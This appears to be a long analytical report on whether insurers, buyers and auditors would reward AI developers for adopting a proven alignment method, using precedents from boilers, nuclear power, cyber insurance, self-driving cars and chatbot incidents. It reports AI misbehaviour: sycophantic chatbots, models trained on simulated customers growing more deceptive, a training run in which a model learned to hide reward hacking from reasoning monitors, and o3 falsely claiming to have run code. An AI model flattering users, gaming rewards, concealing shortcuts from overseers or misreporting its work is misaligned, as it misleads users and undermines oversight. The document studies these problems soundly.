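Car insurers influenced carmakers partly through buyers. They developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and the ratings let buyers compare cars' safety, which they could not judge in a showroom. Insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Trout says that this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But insurers began funding the ratings only after the Second World War, and better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine account for much of the fall. Graham found that carmakers improved safety mostly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators, which suggests that ratings might have helped by affecting carmakers' reputations.

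In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work, and factories later became safer. Employers bought insurance, and the law gave insurers a reason to send in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout, though machinery was improving too.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool formed by insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges more for those it rates as less safe. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the government regulator and the industry's own inspectors. Trout cites a 1981 study that calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had said once in 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an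 accident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This is impressive, but insurers add a margin for profit and uncertainty to their premiums, which makes the implied risk look higher than their actual estimate. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so hindsight may have informed the premiums if they were set after it. The pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation, so others would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. Serious incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, but regulators and the operators' inspections of one another also contributed.

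### Cyber insurance and other failures

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other attacks on computers. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that in more than two decades, cyber insurance has done little to make its customers more secure.

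Cyber insurers had very little data at the start. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data, but victims of most other attacks could keep quiet, and usually did. The data insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) even if it had set it up badly. An insurer that checked more thoroughly risked losing customers to a rival that asked fewer questions. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on its insurance.

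Lawyers made it harder to learn from attacks. Insurers often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and some of those lawyers prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims' lawyers could use that record in court. Omitting this information reduces the company's liability but not its risk of another attack.

Trout views the insurers' record more favorably. In 2017 they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims, below the usual target of 40–60%, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost them about $3 billion. He blames the bad years of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when the sudden shift to working from home created new weaknesses. But if the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. Profits also show only that insurers charged enough in total. An insurer can make money by charging everyone for average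 carelessness, without making anybody more careful, and Trout accepts that the totals are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

Recent evidence from cyber insurance is more encouraging. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Insurers made precautions a condition of cover once they had settled on ones they could check. Schwarcz and Wolff think the market would have matured sooner if governments had required companies to report attacks 20 years earlier, instead of assuming that insurers would gather the data themselves.

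Other kinds of insurance have failed in similar ways. Trout cites research showing that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They had not imagined an attack on that scale, so they had not asked anyone to guard against it. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

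Sceptics think that such results are normal. Insured customers may take less care (moral hazard), so an insurer's inspections and deductibles may only offset the risk that its own policy added. According to Trout, two of the sceptics, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also argue that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may then lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen.

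### The conditions for success, applied to AI

The successes and failures differ in five main ways:

| | Boilers | Anaesthesia | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent losses | Yes | Yes, across the country | No | Yes, but often hidden |
| A precaution that outsiders can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only recently |
| Inspection | Regular visits | Patient records | Regular visits | Mostly questionnaires |
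| Few or coordinated insurers | One specialist led | One covered the Harvard hospitals | One pool | Many competitors |
| Buyers who need cover | Some | Most doctors | All, by law | Some |

A proven alignment method would satisfy part of the second condition from the start. Cyber insurers spent years unsure which protections worked, whereas an AI insurer would already know what to require. It would still have to check that a developer had applied the method in full. A boiler inspector could see a burned plate, but the evidence of how a model was trained is in the developer's private records and code. A questionnaire would invite the same half-truths as in cyber insurance, so the insurer would need access to those records and people who could understand them, most of whom work for the developers.

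Inspection is more practical because there are few leading developers. Trout reports that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies worth more than about $100 million, and a handful of policies that size could pay for permanent teams of inspectors. He suggests that a mutual insurer owned by the developers could borrow their experts. Each developer would then have to show its most valuable secrets to its rivals' staff. Nuclear operators, who rarely compete for the same customers, found this easier to accept.

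Changing threats are a problem even for a method that works today. Trout expects AI insurers to face fewer adaptive opponents than cyber insurers do, provided AI systems don't scheme against their developers. A proven method would deal with that scheming, but criminals would still look for new ways to misuse an aligned model. Insurers would also have to notice if the method stopped working on stronger systems. The ASA revised its standards after three years, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

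The evidence is mixed on whether insurers need frequent losses to improve safety. Boiler insurers learned from hundreds of explosions, yet nuclear insurers did well with hardly any accidents to study. Trout argues that insurers work hardest to prevent rare disasters, because they can't afford to wait for claims. He points to studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. Large losses give insurers a motive to improve safety, though frequent losses help them learn how. AI insurers could gain some of that knowledge by testing models, which is far cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction. They would also have less to learn if an alignment method were already proven.

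Insurers would find it harder to give developers a motive to take a precaution, because an insurer bears losses only up to the limit of its policy. As with Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, a lower premium on limited cover may save a developer much less than the precaution costs. The insurer would then have to refuse to cover developers that don't take the precaution, as cyber insurers now do with companies that lack basic protections.

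Competition would make refusing coverage difficult, because a developer that one insurer turns away can try another, and several start-ups are already competing to insure AI. Trout finds that monopoly insurers and mutuals invest more in preventing losses. But negligence law may give a dominant insurer a reason to resist a new precaution. If one customer adopts it, courts may expect the same of all the insurer's other customers, and the insurer pays when they fall short. CRICO promoted a higher standard anyway, although its customers could meet it at little expense.

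An insurer's refusal to provide cover also has no effect on a developer that can do without insurance. Doctors could hardly practise without malpractice cover, and the law required nuclear operators to buy insurance. The largest technology companies can insure themselves, and Trout says that Google and Microsoft already do so through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

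Insurers might get around this by insuring the developer's customers, as happened with boilers. The Hartford company insured the factories that used boilers, not the firms that made them, yet its standards influenced how boilers were built because owners wanted ones they could insure. Similarly, the insurers of banks, hospitals and software companies could refuse to cover losses from any model built without the proven method. A developer with $100 billion in cash doesn't need an insurer, but it does need customers, and many of them can't operate without insurance, so it would lose sales if it didn't use the method. Insurers also wouldn't have to inspect hundreds of separate businesses, since one audit of a model could serve everyone who uses it, much as one laboratory test served every fire insurer.

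Pressure from customers' insurers would reach only the models that insured businesses buy. A government laboratory, or a developer that kept its most capable system for its own research, would have no customer whose insurer could object.

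## Experiments on what users and markets reward

Where no insurer requires the proven method, adoption depends on how many buyers would choose the aligned model. In one of the earlier examples, adoption required those buyers to account for more than 10% of a developer's revenue. Experiments have not measured that share directly, but some come close by testing whether people like a model better when it misleads them and whether they will pay for a guarantee that it won't.

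### People prefer a chatbot that flatters them

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they flatter their users and agree with them too readily. This is an alignment failure, because people who ask for advice normally want good advice. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common the problem is. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 questions and statements and counted how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did.

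Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When users described deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved 47% of the time.

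Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering version were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In letters to the other person, 75% of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered ones.

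Participants nevertheless thought the flattering version was better. They rated its replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. They often described it as objective or fair. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. This weakens the optimists' case, because much of the harm is to customers, and market pressure should be strongest there. Users rated the flattering chatbot higher even though they damaged their own relationships and hurt the other person in the quarrel, who never used it.

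The experiments don't show that a better-behaved model would lose the market. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody chose between them, and a 13% higher rating doesn't imply 13% more customers. The version that didn't flatter was also openly disapproving, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Few people enjoy disapproval, though a gentler manner might not help much. In one experiment, a warmer tone narrowed the gap in how much people trusted the adviser's integrity but made no significant difference to the other ratings. Participants also gave their ratings straight away, before the advice could go wrong. Someone who lost a friend because of the advice might think less of the chatbot, if they realised the advice was to blame.

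Warning users about a chatbot's flattery may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the chatbot was not human, and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without a description of the harm it can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from an AI and not a person, participants trusted the reply less, but it influenced them just as much.

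People's opinion of a product matters more for adoption than whether it has already swayed them, because users who think less of one chatbot may switch to another. The labels may therefore do more to increase competition than to help the people who read them. But the experiment offered only one chatbot, so it can't show how many users would have switched.

### Training a model to win customers

Developers train models on ratings much like the ones Cheng and colleagues collected. El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small open-weight models, versions of Qwen and Llama, on the choices of simulated customers. The paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, is their name for competitive success at the expense of alignment. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches for the product. GPT-4o-mini played twenty shoppers with different personalities, who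 commented on two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner, and a second method also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments. They ran the same procedure with candidates and voters, and with news stories and social media users. The models had instructions to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked whether they did.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures are less dramatic than they look, because the gains are percentage points above an even split and the increases in deception are relative to low starting points. The 6.3% increase in sales means that the best sales model beat its untrained version in 56.3% of contests, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was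 from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

The first two pairs of figures also combine results from different models. The sales model that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7% more deceptive, and the election model that produced 22.3% more disinformation gained 2.4 points, not 4.9. Results for the models that also learned from comments give a fairer picture:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
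|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training usually made the models less honest. El and Zou made 20 comparisons across two training methods, covering dishonesty and other faults such as encouraging harmful behaviour. The model behaved worse after training in 18 of them. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which won more readers while containing fewer falsehoods. Qwen became more deceptive in sales but gained almost nothing by it.

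Deception also explains little of Llama's success in sales. The trained model won about 559 of 1,000 contests, 59 more than an even split, but wrote only about 3 more misleading pitches. If a company had deleted all 26 misleading pitches and lost those contests, it would still have won 533. The alignment tax here was small, unless the winning style relied on exaggeration too subtle for GPT-4o to catch. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying, with 75 extra wins and 31 extra false posts per 1,000.

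El and Zou checked the sales result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the training made the model more persuasive, but too few of its pitches were misleading to show that people reward lies.

The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches. They never received a product, returned one, wrote a review or bought from the same seller twice. The experiment therefore recreates Akerlof's market for lemons, where buyers can't judge quality, and leaves out the ways real buyers learn about it. It also leaves out the developer's customer, the seller, who in a real market would pay for the model, while the shoppers would have no dealings with the developer. A seller who wanted honest pitches could complain that the model had ignored its instructions, but one who cared only about sales would be satisfied.

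### What people will pay for

A certificate could give buyers information that the shoppers in El and Zou's simulation could not get. One privacy experiment suggests how much people value such information. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 participants use a simulated shopping site. Participants who agreed to use an AI assistant would get a better basket of goods, but their personal data might then leak to a pricing algorithm that would later offer them a worse deal. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery instead of a data leak.

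When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the loss would come from a leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer used it if the loss would come from a leak. The average risk was the same, so the uncertainty put them off.

Participants then bid real money for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. To someone who cares only about average winnings, the label is worth the probability of a leak times the loss. If a leak would cost 40 cents and has a 30% chance of happening, the label is worth 12 cents. On average, participants bid more than the label was worth by this measure.

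This result supports the optimists. People paid for assurance when the risk was explained and the label was reliable, and they seem to have paid partly to avoid uncertainty. A developer with an audited failure rate would have an advantage over rivals that could only promise to be careful. But the label protected the buyer, and participants could not pay to protect strangers. The stakes were also small, since a leak could cost a participant at most a dollar.

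Erlei and colleagues also cite less encouraging field experiments, in which many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for better privacy. They note that real labels are less reliable than the ones in their experiment, and that Apple's privacy labels sometimes contradict what an app does with its users' data. An alignment certificate known to be as unreliable would probably be worth much less than the bids in the experiment suggest.

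Survey answers suggest that people who trust AI more are more likely to pay for it, but not to pay more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people said they would pay for an AI agent was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for personal finance and several other uses, and $2 for emotional support. Greater trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay anything monthly. If half of one group would pay, that factor implies about 60% of a more trusting group would. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly associated with the amount.

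If alignment increased trust, a developer could therefore expect to recover the cost of alignment through extra subscribers. The cost per subscriber might be small, since a method that raised prices by 5% would add 25 cents to a $5 subscription. But people who like AI may both trust it more and buy more of it, in which case making a model more trustworthy would not attract as many extra subscribers. Users' trust is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot is trustworthy, since the flattering chatbot earned more trust than the critical one.

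### Pressure on the visible signs

Buyers who care about alignment can reward only what they see, so a developer may remove the signs of a fault instead of fixing it. Google has measured a version of this problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many models do. Overseers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. If training also puts pressure on the written reasoning, a model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

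Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of such pressure, and a LessWrong post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), quotes the main results. Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

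If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, a 26% increase would bring the number to 126 at the end, and the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen hacking terms fall by more than half and concluded that the problem was going away. Google could tell that it wasn't because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, mentions of these terms stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall.

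This run involved no customers, and training acts on a model far more directly than lost sales do. But a developer that loses business whenever its model is caught misbehaving has a reason to train against whatever catches it. Customers would then see fewer incidents whether the model had improved or had learned to hide its faults. A certificate would be more reliable if it covered how the developer trained the model as well as how the model behaves in tests, because an auditor can check the training against records.

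### The choice nobody has offered

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, deciding for themselves within minutes. A company buying AI for thousands of employees can test a model for weeks, hire experts and consult its insurer. It also has far more to lose if an agent deletes its records. Companies may therefore reward alignment much more than these participants did, at least where misalignment would hurt the company itself. They may reward it less where misalignment would hurt others, as when a sales agent misleads shoppers.

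No experiment has offered people a choice between a system proven to be aligned and one that is not, because no proven method exists. Researchers could still test how buyers would respond to a certificate by using methods already applied to AI, such as the one *PRISM-X* (2026) describes. Participants talk to four models and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one model at random and sell it at cost to anyone who bid at least that much. Suppose a subscription is worth £3 to a participant and costs £2 to provide. Bidding £5 instead of £3 would not change the £2 they pay, while bidding £1 would lose them the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them. Participants therefore do best by bidding what they think the subscription is worth. If two models were identical except that one had an auditor's certificate, the difference between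 a participant's bids would be the value they place on the certificate.

A discrete choice experiment would show what buyers would give up for a proven alignment method. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer how much weight each feature carries. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses this kind of experiment to study which ethical principles people want AI systems to follow. If the features included speed, price and a certificate of alignment, researchers could estimate the largest alignment tax that buyers would accept. Corporate purchasing managers would be the most useful participants, because a few of them may control more spending than thousands of individual subscribers. Their answers would still depend on which AI failures they had recently suffered or read about.

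## How customers have responded to AI failures

Customers' responses to real AI failures are better evidence than experiments of how much business a developer would lose by going without a safety method. Customers have had months or years to react, while participants in an experiment can rate a flattering chatbot within minutes and never use it again.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the optimists' best case. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, expanded cautiously, published safety data voluntarily and had the best safety record. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was more aggressive and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude to safety, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. By 2025 Waymo was ahead,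 Uber had sold its unit and Cruise was about to close. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety contributed to these outcomes, and that regulation played a "small but helpful role".

Regulators seem to have responded more strongly than customers to failures of self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests there, and in 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the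 country, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

Customers had little to do with either outcome. Uber was still testing and had few passengers to lose. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road before it was clear whether passengers would stop using them. Both victims were pedestrians, and pressure from customers is weakest when the harm is to third parties. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. General Motors made a commercial decision to stop funding Cruise, but by then the regulator had closed Cruise's main market.

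### Waymo's passengers and Waymo's regulator

Waymo has grown quickly since then. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, and now operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It has not yet shown that safety is profitable. Alphabet's division for Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million.

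Waymo has also had failures of its own, and in 2026 one of them gave customers and regulators the chance to respond to the same fault. In May its cars drove into closed construction zones on Californian freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall over the problem. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state records to show what happened to demand:

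| Period in 2026 | Freeway service in California | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| April, at its peak | Yes | 330,400 |
| June | No | about 315,000 |
| July and August | Returning gradually from the end of July | about 288,000 |
| September | Returning | about 357,000 |

Rides fell by about 13% between the April peak and the summer, then rose to a record. Hubbard links the dip to the pause in freeway rides, which made the service less useful, so fear may not have caused even this modest fall. Passengers returned once freeway rides resumed.

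Customers came back to Waymo before it had fixed a fault in its driverless cars. On 5 November, three of the cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that it had corrected the problem (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same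 Day*).

Passengers might reasonably have concluded that Waymo's service was getting safer. The company reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove 18% further. But construction workers are the people most exposed to a car in a closed lane, and they are not Waymo's customers. The DMV mentioned those workers when it explained the ban.

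According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order didn't apply. This favours the optimists, because Waymo may have been protecting its reputation, though it could also have been trying to avoid lawsuits or a second ban.

### Tesla's customers

Tesla is the hardest of the four companies to fit into the optimists' account. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to tell how much its attitude to safety would hurt its business. So far, customers have penalized it very little. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes but needs a human ready to take over. The system had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, and more than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered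 in North America came with a subscription, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. People put off by Tesla's record may have bought another make of car, so these figures may overstate how relaxed most drivers are. Tesla's worldwide deliveries fell by 2%, but prices, competition and opinions of Elon Musk also affect deliveries.

Tesla's robotaxis have grown despite early trouble. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. That number is hard to judge without knowing how far the Cybercabs drove. The federal road safety regulator is examining a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones and is also reviewing the evidence Tesla used to certify the Cybercab, according to *Tesla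 Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026). The regulator has also investigated Waymo over cars that failed to slow or stop properly for school buses.

Tesla and Waymo both carry passengers in Austin, but their mileage is weak evidence of whether people choose the more careful company. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there without a safety monitor in one week of October, more than Waymo's average of 406,000. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo's figure dates from the spring, and that Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla nationally. Mileage is also a poor measure of demand, since nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no passenger aboard. A better test would compare rides per available car, at similar fares, before and after a well-publicised crash.

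The self-driving case therefore shows that a careless company can lose its market, but officials with the power to withdraw permission to operate caused the clearest losses. Developers can release most chatbots without the kind of permit a driverless taxi needs. Harmful advice from a chatbot may also go unnoticed, while a taxi crash leaves a damaged car and often a video.

### The GPT-4o update

Customers helped cause a fault in ChatGPT in 2025, and also helped get it removed. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and it began to praise almost anything users told it. OpenAI explained a week later that the new version had done well in automated tests and that users in a trial had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that its manner was slightly off. The company had not tested specifically for flattery before release, and it trusted the users' approval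 over the experts' doubts. It also admitted adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have made the model more eager to please.

Within days users were posting absurd examples, including one of the model congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. No court or regulator had ordered either step. This supports the optimists, because public embarrassment changed both the product and the company's stated policy in less than two weeks.

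But the flattery was crude enough for users to recognise and laugh at. In the trial, users had approved of the same behaviour when they met it in their own conversations, much as people did in the flattery experiments. OpenAI might have kept a subtler version. There is also no sign that OpenAI lost much business over the episode. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August. It might have grown faster without the episode, but any loss was too small to show in these figures.

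In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Many complained that they had lost a warm companion, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 friendlier. These users wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April update, and many valued its writing style or had built their work around it. Still, OpenAI responded to customer pressure by making its product less flattering in April and warmer in August.

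The group that wanted GPT-4o back was loud but probably small. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, and the figure understates the model's appeal because free users could not select it. OpenAI went ahead despite protests, which it had not done in August 2025. A developer can evidently ignore a small group of customers, whether they are careful buyers or people who prefer a worse-behaved model.

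Users have also tolerated dishonesty from a more capable model. OpenAI's o3, released in the same month as the flattering update, sometimes claimed to have run code or checked facts when it had not. Many people switched to it anyway because it was better at difficult work, including at least one critic of the industry who had hoped for more from consumer pressure. Developers later reduced this kind of lying, which frustrates users and is fairly easy to catch. The switch suggests that buyers will accept some misalignment to get a more capable model, and that an alignment tax that buyers notice could therefore reduce sales.

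### The Grok scandals

Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. In May 2025 Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, deleted posts and rewrote the instructions.

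Grok's sales rose after its Hitler posts. xAI released a stronger model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and Appfigures, which tracks app sales, estimated that Grok's daily revenue on iPhones rose from about $99,000 to $419,000 within two days of the launch. The new model explains the jump better than the scandal does, and the posts may have put off some customers who don't appear in the figures. Still, by this estimate, xAI more than quadrupled Grok's daily iPhone revenue by offering a more capable product just after one of the industry's worst public failures. The posts did not deter every large customer either, since the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI within a week.

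A more serious scandal followed at the end of 2025, when users on X told Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This was mainly misuse, since Grok did what its users asked. The victims were other people, so dissatisfied customers were unlikely to stop it.

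Governments reacted faster than customers. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made the feature a reason to subscribe. It then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Investors put $20 billion into the company in a deal announced while the scandal was in the news. Apptopia, which estimates app use, put Grok's share of the American chatbot market at about 18% in January, up from 14% in December. Heavy promotion on X may explain much of that growth, but there was no visible boycott.

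The two chatbot cases suggest that a company's response to a fault depends largely on whether its users mind it. OpenAI withdrew a model that embarrassed its customers. xAI restricted a feature that many of its customers wanted, but only after governments stepped in.

### What businesses check before they buy

Businesses could be the careful buyers that the optimists' case depends on, but there is little good evidence of how they choose, and much of it comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 and asked why businesses switched models. Security and safety came first at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. Anthropic advertises its models as safe, so Menlo had reason to welcome this result. "Security and safety" also combines different concerns. A manager worried about leaked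 customer records would have chosen it, and so would one worried about an AI with hidden aims, but the first worry is much more common.

Businesses also switch suppliers less often than such answers suggest. In a smaller Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders in 2025, only 11% had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A developer that refused to adopt a proven method might therefore keep most of its business customers for some time, unless the method's absence gave them a strong reason to leave.

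The failures that businesses report are mostly ordinary mistakes. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,993 people in 2025. About half of those whose organisations used AI had seen it cause at least one problem, and nearly a third had seen problems from inaccurate answers. Buyers who have suffered from errors will test for them. Their testing will encourage adoption of an alignment method that makes models more reliable at everyday work, but will do much less for a method that mainly prevents rare cases of a model deliberately acting against its users.

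Purchasing requirements show the same priorities. Many companies ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the supplier protects data and keeps its service running. The examination doesn't test an AI model's goals. American universities often use a questionnaire called HECVAT, whose newer versions include questions about AI, such as whether the customer can switch the AI features off and whether the supplier logs what they do and limits what a language model is allowed to do. Those precautions would reduce the damage from a misaligned model, and they resemble the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But a supplier could answer every question well and still sell a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being observed.

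To detect that, a buyer would need to know how the developer trained the model, what it found in tests for deception and whether it had left out any results. Few buyers could obtain such records or understand them. Most would need someone else who could examine the records for them.

### Audits as a signal to buyers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get secure access to a developer's confidential information, check its safety claims and publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on, much as accountants do with company finances. Brundage works for an organisation that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for companies that test or insure AI, so some of them would benefit if the idea spread, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. An audit would let a careful developer show buyers that its product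 is safer than its rivals', whereas sellers in Akerlof's used-car market have no way to show that their cars are better.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and mostly examine particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for all the most capable AI, and they want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the developer's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

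A first-level audit might not reveal that a developer had left out the expensive parts of a proven alignment method. A second-level audit would make such cheating harder, but only the highest level could rule it out. Even that guarantee covers only deception by the company. An honest developer can still misunderstand its own model, so the auditor would also need tests that a deceptive model couldn't pass. A proven method would reduce the need for such tests.

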